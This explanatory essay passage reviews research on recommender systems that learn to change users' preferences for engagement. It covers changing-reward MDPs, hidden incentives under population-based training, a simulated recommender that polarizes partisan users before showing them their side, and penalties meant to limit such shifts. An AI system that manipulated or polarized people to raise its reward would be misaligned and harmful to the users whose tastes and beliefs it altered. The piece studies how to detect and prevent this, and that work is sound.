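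I think that is right about changes during the test, which a quick gain does rule out, but the new ranking may be a better fit to preferences that the feed had already changed. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who began with preferences of 0.6 for documentaries and 0.4 for clips, has spent years on a ranked feed that reversed those numbers. The company now tests a ranking that raises the share of clips from 50% to 90%. The feed's value to this person rises from 0.50 to 0.58 on the first day, and the person's preferences don't change during the test. Measured by the original preferences, the value falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

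The comparison groups have the same problem, because most of these groups had used ranked feeds for years. Even the X users who started with the chronological feed had probably seen the ranked one, since it was the default until they switched.

Political attitudes are a poor stand-in for tastes. People stay loyal to a party for decades, and their friends, families and newspapers reinforce that loyalty. Few people are as attached to a type of video. The results from X are consistent with this difference, since opinions on current issues changed but partisanship didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. Tastes in entertainment might shift faster than either, but these experiments didn't measure them.

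Longer trials sometimes find much larger effects. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) reports an experiment on the music service Pandora that varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month test would have shown. There is no particular reason to expect attitudes to behave similarly, since being driven away by ads is a different process from coming to like what a feed shows. Even if they did, an effect of 0.05 SD after a month would become 0.15 SD, which is still modest.

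Experiments on individuals also miss effects that reach all users at once. A person who moves to a chronological feed still sees posts from people and publishers who write for the ranked feed, and still has friends who use it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that many publishers say they respond to ranking changes in ways such experiments don't capture.

These replies explain how a large shift in tastes could have escaped notice, but they aren't evidence that one happened. The direct evidence supports smaller changes: people learn which ads to trust, keep following accounts that a feed introduced them to, and use an app less after a month away from it.

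Several platforms have long kept some users on chronological feeds (Twitter's group dated from 2016), so they could find out more without starting a new experiment. A company could ask everyone it had assigned to either the chronological or the ranked feed, including people who had quit, to rate the same hundred videos. If the two groups had started out alike, and the ranked group gave higher ratings than the chronological group to the kinds of video that the ranking favors, that would be a lasting shift in taste.

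## Why optimizing long-term engagement rewards changing the user

A recommender can learn to change people's tastes even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose a system trained by reinforcement learning shows some people clips about celebrity feuds in March, and those people click more in April. Training credits the March clips with part of the April clicks. The calculation is the same whether the clips revealed an interest those people already had or gave them a new one. The system needs only data in which some early recommendations lead to more clicks later, not a concept of a preference.

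Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2022 that long-horizon training creates a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

### When actions change the reward function

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and an unchanging reward function that scores each step.

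Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person's reward function change. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process adds θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule gives the probability of each new pair of s, the state of the world, and θ, given the current pair and the system's action. An action can therefore change both the world and how the person judges actions.

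The designers then have to decide which θ should score each step. One answer is to use the person's cognitive state at that step, which the paper calls the real-time reward objective:

total reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

Scoring each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment sounds reasonable, since that is the person who has to live through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already use this objective implicitly, because users click according to their preferences at the time. Users also give ratings that way, so a company that replaced clicks with ratings as the reward would still be rewarding its system for changing the people who give the ratings.

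### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracies, so he values the first showing at −100 points. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at 100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original preferences.

The table counts doing nothing as zero and compares two ways of scoring a policy that always shows Bob conspiracies.

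| Number of steps | By Bob's preferences at each step | By Bob's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

Influencing Bob breaks even over two steps and gains points over three or more. Under the earlier split between fit and shift, the 800-point gain after ten steps is a 1,000-point loss in fit plus an 1,800-point gain from the shift. The original Bob would object at every step, but the total counts his objection only at the first step, before his preferences change.

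Many systems discount later rewards instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps. If each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, influencing Bob indefinitely is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for models with two cognitive states, where the person starts in one and can't return after moving to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. However much reward the system loses at first, enough slightly better steps will make up for it.

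The theorem applies equally to changes that people would welcome. If Bob had disliked his first opera and then come to love opera, the numbers could be the same. The theorem shows that there is a reward for changing him, but not which of his preferences should count.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A system rewarded for changing users won't necessarily learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behavior more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

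"Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that a system causes in its own input data. A recommender could change what its users like or who its users are. A news site that recommends inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, and the remaining readers may be easier to predict. This change in audience can then raise the system's score, much as changing readers' preferences can, and training can reward both.

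The researchers tested for hidden incentives with a very simple game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. Because the researchers trained it only on the current reward, it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each copy was still learning only from its current reward. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round had higher scores at selection, so they were more likely to survive.

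Q-learning, a supposedly myopic method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the test even without this selection. In three of five runs, it ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after cooperating, so its estimate of the current choice's value includes some of the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article raised that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based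 training caused more change than equally accurate ones without it. Some drift was inevitable because the simulation always raised interest in a topic when it showed an article, so the relevant result is the additional change under population-based training.

A company does something similar when it tests several rankings for months and keeps the one with the best retention. Each ranking may be optimized only for the next click, but the company is still selecting for effects on users that take months to appear. If one ranking does better because it changed people's tastes, the company will keep it without knowing that this was the reason.

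The researchers tried to fix this by moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from its earlier actions. This "context swapping" worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Polarizing users before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that plans ahead. They define "user tampering" as manipulating users' opinions or preferences to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

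Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The five users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. This rule is based on research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, though the rule greatly simplifies those findings.

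After training with Q-learning, the system spent roughly the first quarter of each session with left-wing users learning what they liked. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it recommended left-wing articles to these users, who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user because it couldn't polarize that user. It used the same strategy on partisan users who weren't in its training.

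By a rough calculation, the system might gain little from changing the user's preferences. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from the strong left user if the chance of a click stayed at 40%. Suppose the system instead used the first 15 recommendations on articles with a 10% chance of a click, and this raised the chance for left-wing articles to 75%. It would get 1.5 clicks from the first 15 recommendations and 11.25 from the next 15, for a total of 12.75. With only 20 recommendations, the same plan would get 5.25 clicks, compared with 8 from showing only left-wing articles at 40%.

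The polarizing policy also had little advantage in the simulation. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarizing policy even though a safer one did about as well. The result is also somewhat encouraging, since a company might be able to rule out such policies without losing much reward. A company would probably reject this one after a short A/B test anyway, because engagement is low while the system is polarizing people.

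The result depends on the simulation's rule that opposing articles polarize people, and the simulated system, which makes 30 recommendations from three sources, is far simpler than a real feed. The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find a way to raise engagement by changing users when one exists, but it doesn't show that one exists for real users.

### Why looking only one step ahead isn't enough

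A myopic system isn't rewarded for the future clicks that a changed taste brings, so it has much less incentive to give up clicks now to change someone's taste. But it can still change people by recommending what they currently like. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of feedback loop.

In the simulation, the user has an interest level μ in each item and clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and not clicking lowers it by δ. (For some items δ is negative, so clicks reduce interest.) If μ is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so the expected change is 0.73δ − 0.27δ = 0.46δ. With δ at 0.01, the highest value in the simulation, showing the item 100 times would raise the chance of a click to about 83%. An item whose μ starts below zero would tend to become less appealing.

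Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each of which showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. One was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most, without planning ahead. Another was given the rate at which each interest would grow and chose the items that would bring the most clicks in the long run. This second recommender drove interests to extremes fastest, followed by the first. Two that had to estimate the user's interests by experimenting were slower, and random recommendations were slowest, though even those caused some drift. All except the random recommender soon narrowed the feed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest.

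The researchers prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interests eventually become extreme if a system keeps showing the same item forever. Adding enough new items can prevent this if the system also limits how often it shows each one. The model's "items" can also be whole categories, such as celebrity news, which a feed can show indefinitely even as individual posts change. The model leaves out boredom, which would often stop a taste from growing.

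A shorter horizon can even make harmful influence more likely. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with a short horizon can't learn strategies that take many steps and has less time to make up for what it initially loses by influencing someone. But it also ignores later losses. Their example is clickbait, which gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system with a short horizon would always recommend it, while one with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it. Google's short tests, which favored more ads, had the same problem.

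So optimizing engagement over a longer period can reduce influence that eventually lowers engagement while encouraging influence that raises it. If people enjoy their new tastes and keep clicking, the longer period does not penalize the system for changing their tastes.

### Removing credit for changed preferences

Designers could try to keep long-term planning but remove the reward for changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts with a diagram of how an action leads to reward. A recommendation can bring a click directly, or it can change the user's preferences, which then affect later clicks. The paper's method rewards the system for the first path but not the second.

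To do this, training calculates the reward that an action would earn if the user's preferences developed as they would have without it. The designers have to estimate that development, and the paper suggests three ways:

- simulate how preferences would change under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations;
- assume a rule for how preferences normally change;
- hold preferences fixed at their current values.

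If training holds Bob's preferences fixed as they were before he saw any conspiracy content, showing him that content three times scores −300 instead of +100, so the system does nothing. If his friends later turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the method will hold his new preferences fixed instead, and the system will show him conspiracy content. The method removes the reward for changing Bob, but it doesn't protect or try to restore his old preferences.

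An agent with the new objective can earn much less reward. In the paper's toy example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10 points, while an agent with the new objective takes the long path and earns 1. A company that used this objective would give up any engagement that came from changing users, including changes they'd be glad of. If a playlist led someone to love jazz, the objective would not count that person's later enjoyment of jazz.

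Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three ways of estimating preferences slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, as they did under random recommendations. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which is enough to change their interests in this simulation.

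The method is therefore safe only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people encounter many competing influences. The research on mere exposure gives some reason to doubt that tastes in video are stable. The method also requires an estimate of how someone's preferences would have developed without the recommendations. Experiments can't supply this estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the recommendations.

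### How much of a gain comes from the user's original favorites

A recommender may get more clicks by understanding users better or by influencing them. *Understanding or Manipulation* proposes a benchmark to separate the two. Before seeing any recommendations, simulated users score every item individually, and each user's highest-scoring items are treated as their initial favorites. Different recommenders then interact with the users, and the benchmark records how many clicks each recommender gets and what share of them go to those favorites.

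The researchers built two of their four sets of simulated users from real data, one from search logs and the other from click records from NetEase's games. For each, they compared a ranking that followed users' initial preferences with one optimized only for clicks.

| Simulated users | Ranking | Share of shown items clicked | Share of clicks on initial favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Initial preferences | 19.6% | 84% |
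| Search | Most clicks | 23.2% | 55% |
| Games | Initial preferences | 43.8% | nearly 100% |
| Games | Most clicks | 55.2% | 57% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough count of clicks on initial favorites. For every 100 items shown in the games data, that count falls from about 44 to 31, while total clicks rise from 44 to 55. So clicks on items outside the users' initial favorites rise by more than total clicks do. The search data show the same pattern.

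That is a useful warning about click rates, but "manipulation" is a strong word. The benchmark counts any preference change that raises clicks or revenue as manipulation, including a welcome new interest. Someone may also have liked an item almost as much as their favorites from the start. In the search data, the ranking optimized for clicks mainly reordered the results on one page, often putting a mediocre result first, which made the others seem more relevant by comparison. This effect could disappear as soon as the user leaves the page.

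The games data include changes over several rounds. The benchmark measures how far each user's ordered list of favorites has moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different list. The click-seeking ranking produced a shift of 0.77 and the ranking that followed initial preferences produced 0.65, so most of the measured change happened without any attempt to maximize clicks.

The benchmark also suggests that influence can spread through training records, because a model that only predicts clicks can learn part of an earlier system's strategy from them. The researchers trained ordinary prediction models on records from the click-seeking policy in the games data. Models that used people's most recent clicks got more clicks than similar models that didn't, but a smaller share went to initial favorites. For one type of model, the click rate rose from 45.7% to 49.5%, while the favorites'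 share fell from 69% to 61%. When most of the training records came from the ranking that followed initial preferences, the models that used recent clicks lost their advantage in click rate.

### What is known about real recommenders

The simulations show that an incentive to change users can exist and that a learning system can find it. Determining whether a deployed recommender has acted on that incentive requires data on observed behavior, not simulated users.

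Some platforms have moved toward longer horizons. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook papers, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that the company had begun using reinforcement learning in its systems. The first describes a general platform for reinforcement learning. The second is about controlling how often Facebook delivers products to users, not choosing what to put in a feed. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, which is one kind of harmful influence.

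More recent evidence is mixed. X's published formula scores one post at a time and doesn't account for long-term effects, although the people who set its weights can. In 2025, Bakhshi and colleagues added a long-term signal to a one-step score by ranking videos partly on whether users would say they were likely to return. A video could score well by serving an old interest or by creating a new one, and the published figures don't separate the two. Sessions barely rose in that test, so any gain from changed tastes during it must have been tiny.

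Tampering would be hard to detect from a platform's ordinary records. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a company keeps retraining a system, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Rystrøm used Amazon's book ratings to test a related theory, that big technology companies have to keep getting better at predicting customers to secure their revenue. If so, Amazon's recommender should have made it harder for readers to change their preferences. He found a rise in this difficulty, which is consistent with the theory, but ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether training rewarded the recommender for keeping tastes fixed.

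A company could test for tampering more directly by training two versions of its recommender on the same data, one rewarded for later engagement and one not, and comparing their users in an experiment with a post-period, like Google's. It would be evidence of tampering if the long-horizon version repeatedly gave up clicks at first, left its users with different tastes from the other group's, and later gained engagement because of those new tastes. A difference in the recommendations alone wouldn't be enough, since the long-horizon version might just have learned to avoid clickbait.

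## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

Running two recommenders side by side for months can reveal a preference shift, but only after it has happened to thousands of people. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose estimating such shifts in advance. A company would use records of past behavior to model how its users change, then try a new recommender on simulated users to estimate how it would shift their preferences. It could also use the simulated users to train a recommender that causes smaller shifts.

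### From logged choices to preferences

At each step, a platform's log records a slate, which is the set of items the recommender offered, and the item the user chose from it. The log doesn't contain preferences, so the researchers connect preferences to choices with a choice model, a formula for how likely someone is to pick each item. They use a version of a standard one, the conditional logit:

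probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β x·u)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". As before, x·u is the item's value to a user with preferences u, and β sets how consistently the user picks what they value most. Suppose half the items in a slate are worth 1 to a user and the other half are worth 0. The user picks one of the better items 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

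The researchers then train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict a user's next preferences from the user's slates and choices so far. Its output is a belief, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. The choice model converts this belief into a probability for each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network to give the user's actual choice a higher probability. The researchers don't have to label the preferences or specify how they change. If the choice model is right, a network that predicts the tenth choice well from the first nine must have learned something about how preferences change.

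In the simulations of polarized users and news readers, researchers had to write the rule for preference change themselves. Carroll and colleagues learn it from data and assume only the choice model. They argue that they need some such assumption because it seems too difficult to learn users' preferences, how they change, and how they lead to choices all at once.

To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the company repeats four steps:

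1. The network outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, given the history so far.
2. The new recommender produces a slate from the same history.
3. The choice model gives the odds for each item, and the simulation draws a choice.
4. The simulation adds the slate and the choice to the history.

Each run produces one possible future for one user. Averaging many runs gives the likely spread of that user's preferences at each later step, and repeating this for many users gives a forecast for the whole population.

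The old recommender may already have shifted existing users' tastes, and a forecast that starts today would miss this. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One estimates a user's preferences at the start of the log from their later choices. The other uses those starting preferences to predict how they would have developed under a different recommender. This second task was harder, and its estimates were somewhat worse than the ordinary forecasts.

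For all of these networks, the estimated effect of the feed could include outside influences. Suppose a platform shows more chess videos to people whose friends have taken up chess, but its log doesn't include friends. The log will contain chess slates followed by a growing interest in chess, even if the friends caused both. Economists have a related problem when people repeat a choice, because the first choice may have caused the second, or they may have liked the item all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* traces this problem back to work from 1981. Random variation in past slates helps with both problems, and most platforms have some from their experiments.

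### Two safe shifts and a penalty

A forecast of how preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few ways preferences could change over time that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call safe shifts. They treat large departures from these as a reason for concern, without trying to define a bad shift. The method is deliberately cautious, so it will sometimes penalize a harmless or welcome change.

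The first safe shift is no change, so the user keeps their initial preferences, u₀. The researchers call this proposal very crude because people's tastes change for many reasons. The second is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be how someone's preferences would develop if they could see all existing content and had full control over their own development. Since no such person exists, the researchers instead use the preferences, nₜ, that the user would have at step t if a recommender had been choosing items at random.

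They measure the distance from a safe shift by valuing the same items twice:

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, and vₜ is the preferences they would have under the safe shift (either u₀ or nₜ). E averages over the possible sequences of events, and Σ sums over the steps. When vₜ is u₀, D is the shift term from the earlier split between fit and shift, summed over time.

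The penalized objective subtracts both distances from engagement:

Σ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁·D(initial) − ν₂·D(natural)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Each distance contains the current value xₜ·uₜ, so collecting terms and rescaling gives a simpler form:

Σ E[xₜ·uₜ + w₁·xₜ·u₀ + w₂·xₜ·nₜ]

The first term is the value of the item to the user as they are now. The second is its value to the user as they were at the start, and the third is its value to the user as they would be after random recommendations. The new weights are w₁ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and w₂ = ν₂/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂). In the experiments, all three terms count equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ at one third each. If the two penalties added up to 1, the user's current preferences would drop out altogether. (One printed version of the training procedure adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward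 shifts. The formula in the same appendix has the right sign.)

The penalty can distinguish between the two feeds in the earlier example, which both had a value of 0.58. Feed A was nearly all documentaries and left the user's preferences at (0.6, 0.4). Feed B was nearly all clips and moved them to (0.4, 0.6). Suppose random recommendations would have moved the user's preferences to (0.55, 0.45). With equal weights, A scores 0.58 + 0.58 + 0.54 = 1.70, while B scores 0.58 + 0.42 + 0.46 = 1.46. Training on engagement alone would favor neither feed, but training on the penalized objective would favor A.

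However, D counts only changes in taste that affect the value of the items the user chooses. A feed split evenly between documentaries and clips is worth 0.50 under either set of preferences, so D would be zero even if the user's tastes had reversed. Unlike an ordinary distance, D can also be negative. This happens when the user likes the feed less than they would have with their old tastes, and the penalty then becomes a bonus.

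### Users who choose their own preferences

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because checking an estimate of someone's preferences requires knowing the real ones. In the simulation, items and preferences are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for exact opposites. The pool of content covers the circle evenly, so a random item has an average value of zero for every user.

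Users start with preferences around 130°. The researchers made β vary around the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a peak of 4 at 270°. Users with preferences near 270° therefore choose more predictably, and a recommender can get more engagement from them. But 270° is far from where users start, and an item there is worth −0.77 to a typical new user. Under random recommendations, users mostly drift the other way, toward 80°. An item at 270° would be worth −0.98 to a user whose preferences had reached 80°.

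The researchers modeled how users change by adapting an economic theory from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), in which people partly choose how they judge their own experiences. Someone considering a new worldview works out what they would do if they held it. They then score that action by both worldviews, giving weight λ to the current one and 1 − λ to the new one. A trait called mindset flexibility sets these weights.

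Suppose someone values an evening of documentaries at 6 and an evening of clips at 4. If they became a fan of clips, they would watch clips and value the evening at 9. Staying as they are scores 6. Changing scores 4λ + 9(1 − λ), where λ is the weight on their current preferences. This is 4.5 if λ is 0.9 and 6.5 if λ is 0.5. This person will change if λ is below 0.6.

In the theory's online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues consider people who don't foresee that they might change again later. They prove that whenever such a person switches to a new worldview and a new activity, the person values the new activity under the new worldview more than they valued the old activity under the old one. Under the old worldview, though, the new activity is always worth less than the old one. In this version of the theory, a survey taken after each change would therefore show satisfaction going up, and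 the person's earlier self would disagree every time, as with feed B.

Carroll and colleagues set λ at 0.9 and made users' choice of preferences partly random. They also modeled users' expectations about the feed, since a taste for clips is convenient only if the feed keeps showing them. The modeled users expect whatever is common in the current slate to be even more common in the next one. After a slate that is two-thirds clips, for example, they expect about eight-ninths clips. A one-sided feed can therefore make a taste for what it shows look worth acquiring.

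The training data consisted of 10,000 logs of ten steps each, with a quarter set aside for checking. In half the logs, each slate concentrated on a randomly chosen part of the circle. In the other half, the recommender offered an even mix 80% of the time. Real logs contain far less random variation, because platforms mostly show what they expect people to like.

### What the penalty changed

The researchers first trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users. Two were myopic, and two used reinforcement learning to plan over a long horizon. The researchers calculated the results from the users' true rules of behavior. The first three columns of figures show the total value of the items users chose, and the last two show the shift, which is engagement minus their value under each set of safe preferences.

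| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Shift from initial | Shift from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement but the feed that least fit users' initial preferences. A randomly drawn item is worth zero on average, so the feed's value under initial preferences measures how much better it fits them than random selection. The long-horizon recommender scored −0.08, about the same as random selection. All of its engagement of 7.49 came from the preference shift. The recommender moved users toward the part of the circle where people are predictable, then gave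 them what they had come to want.

The myopic recommender also shifted its users' preferences, though about half as much. Replacing it with the long-horizon recommender raises engagement by 1.78. Measured from initial preferences, that gain is a 3.85 increase in shift minus a 2.07 loss in fit. Measured from natural preferences, it is a 4.88 increase in shift minus a 3.10 loss in fit. A company that compared only the engagement figures would see a 31% improvement.

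The penalty removed nearly all of the preference shift caused by the long-horizon recommender, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "slightly lower engagement", which understates the drop. Compared with the ordinary myopic recommender, the penalized one had only 8% less engagement and produced three times as much value by users' initial preferences. This comparison is the relevant one for a company that currently uses a myopic system.

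Users' tastes still drifted somewhat under the penalized recommender, and its feed suited their initial preferences better than their current ones: it was worth 6.21 by the initial preferences and 5.28 by the current ones. Carroll and colleagues combine several measures partly to avoid a system that tries to keep preferences static, but the combination apparently didn't avoid this completely.

Adding the penalty to the myopic recommender slightly raised engagement, from 5.71 to 6.20. This increase is probably luck more than a general benefit. A myopic system optimizes the penalized score at each step without planning for later ones, and the researchers describe the resulting behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

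The researchers rank the four recommenders by the sum of the first three columns. The penalized long-horizon recommender scores highest, at 16.05, followed by the penalized myopic one at 12.90, the ordinary myopic one at 9.69 and the ordinary long-horizon one at 6.33. But the penalized recommenders were trained to increase this sum, so their high scores show mainly that the training worked. A satisfaction survey has the same weakness once a platform trains on it.

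### When the user model is only an estimate

A real company wouldn't know its users' true rules of behavior, so the researchers repeated the exercise using the learned user model both to train recommenders and to score them. They did this only for long-horizon recommenders. The table compares these recommenders' true scores with the learned model's scores, both calculated with the same three-part sum.

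| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum | True shift from initial | Estimated shift from initial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.13 | 0.84 |

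Both penalized recommenders beat both unpenalized ones by a wide margin on both the estimated and the true scores. For this comparison, which matters most, Carroll and colleagues are right that the estimates preserve the relative ordering of the policies. But the learned model's estimates reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders, ranking the one trained directly on the simulated users second when it is actually the better of the two.

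The sizes of the estimates are less reliable than their order. In all four cases, the learned model's estimates were closer to the middle than the true scores, so the harmful recommenders looked milder than they were and the penalized ones looked a little worse. For the first recommender in the table, the model estimated engagement of 5.58 instead of the true 7.49, and it underestimated the shift by more than 40%. A company using this estimate to reject any recommender with a shift above 5 would have approved this one.

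The method could help a company choose between a clearly manipulative recommender and a clearly safer one, but it is a poor basis for a fixed limit. It's also unclear how well it compares recommenders that are more alike, such as whether its estimates would correctly rank an ordinary myopic system above an ordinary long-horizon one, because the learned-model test didn't include the myopic recommenders.

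### What would change with real users

The researchers made users easy to please at one point on the simulation's circle so that a long-horizon recommender could benefit from manipulation. They acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property. The figure of 7.57 therefore shows that the method can detect a large shift when one exists, but it doesn't estimate how far any real feed moves people.

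The simulated users also had to choose something from every slate, so they could never respond to the system's influence by closing the app. The researchers point out that a "none of these" option would be easy to add. It might reduce the reward for pushing people through a stretch of content they dislike, but it would also reintroduce selection, since the most dissatisfied users would drop out of the data.

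The choice model is harder to fix. When the researchers tested a moderately wrong one, with incorrect values of β, the estimated preferences were still about as good as those from exact calculation. Larger errors made the results worse. In these tests, wrong choice models also predicted choices less accurately, so a company could try several models and keep the one that predicts best.

Accurate predictions of choices don't guarantee accurate estimates of preferences. Someone who picks clips over documentaries 73% of the time may value clips 1 point more and have a β of 1, or value them 0.25 points more and have a β of 4. Both explanations predict the same choices between the two, but a reversal of the preference would be four times as large in the first case. If months on a feed make someone's choices more consistent without changing what they value, a model with a fixed β will show a preference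 shift that never happened. The simulation limited this problem by fixing the length of every preference vector and assuming a choice rule. With real users, that length is unknown, and researchers can't check their estimates against the true preferences.

Random recommendations may also be a poor approximation of natural change. The simulated pool contained every kind of content equally. Suppose a real pool is 90% clips and people come to like whatever they see, as in the mere-exposure rule. Random recommendations would then gradually move someone's preferences from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.9). By these "natural" preferences, feed B is worth 0.82 and feed A 0.18. With equal weights, B now scores 1.82 on the penalized objective and A 1.34, so the penalty favors the feed that reversed the person's tastes. The pool may also be 90% clips partly because creators have spent years making what the ranked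 feed rewards.

A realistic forecast would also have to include what the company does next, because a recommender that retrains every day on new data won't follow the same rule for long. In the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied, most of the lasting effect probably came from the recommender's updated model of its users, so a forecast that assumed the recommender wouldn't update could have missed it.

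### The search for a test on real data

There doesn't appear to be a published test of the whole method on real users, though several studies cover parts of the problem. Facebook ran its simulations of preference amplification on both real and synthetic data sets, but a formula determined how users' tastes changed. Researchers have modeled drifting preferences from time-stamped behavior since at least 2009, mostly to improve predictions, which doesn't require knowing whether the recommender caused the drift.

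Another approach is to measure behavior instead of estimating hidden preferences. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a way to avoid the choice model, though it no longer captures the preferences themselves. The Barrier-to-Exit measure that Rystrøm applied to Amazon is one example. It comes from *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), which holds that a person's preferences are ultimately impossible to quantify and calculates the measure from film ratings. The measure doesn't require a theory of choice, but it describes a recommender already in use and doesn't forecast the effects of an unreleased one.

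Better data on people may be coming from research on chatbots. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether conversational systems keep up when a user's preferences change, for example when a life event implies a new preference that the user hasn't yet mentioned. Its simulated users change according to structured rules, which the researchers tuned to data from real people followed over time. They are releasing the human data for direct study of preference change. Testing Carroll and colleagues' method would also require slates, choices and more than one recommender, but the data could show whether people's preferences change roughly as fast as simulations assume.

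Platforms already have most of the data needed to test the user model properly. A company that has run ten different rankings in long experiments could train the model on data from nine of them, forecast what users would choose under the tenth, and compare the forecast with what they actually chose. It could repeat this with each ranking left out in turn. To check preferences as well as choices, it would also need users from every experimental group to rate the same items, as in the comparison of ranked and chronological feeds suggested earlier.

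### Capping the shift instead of pricing it

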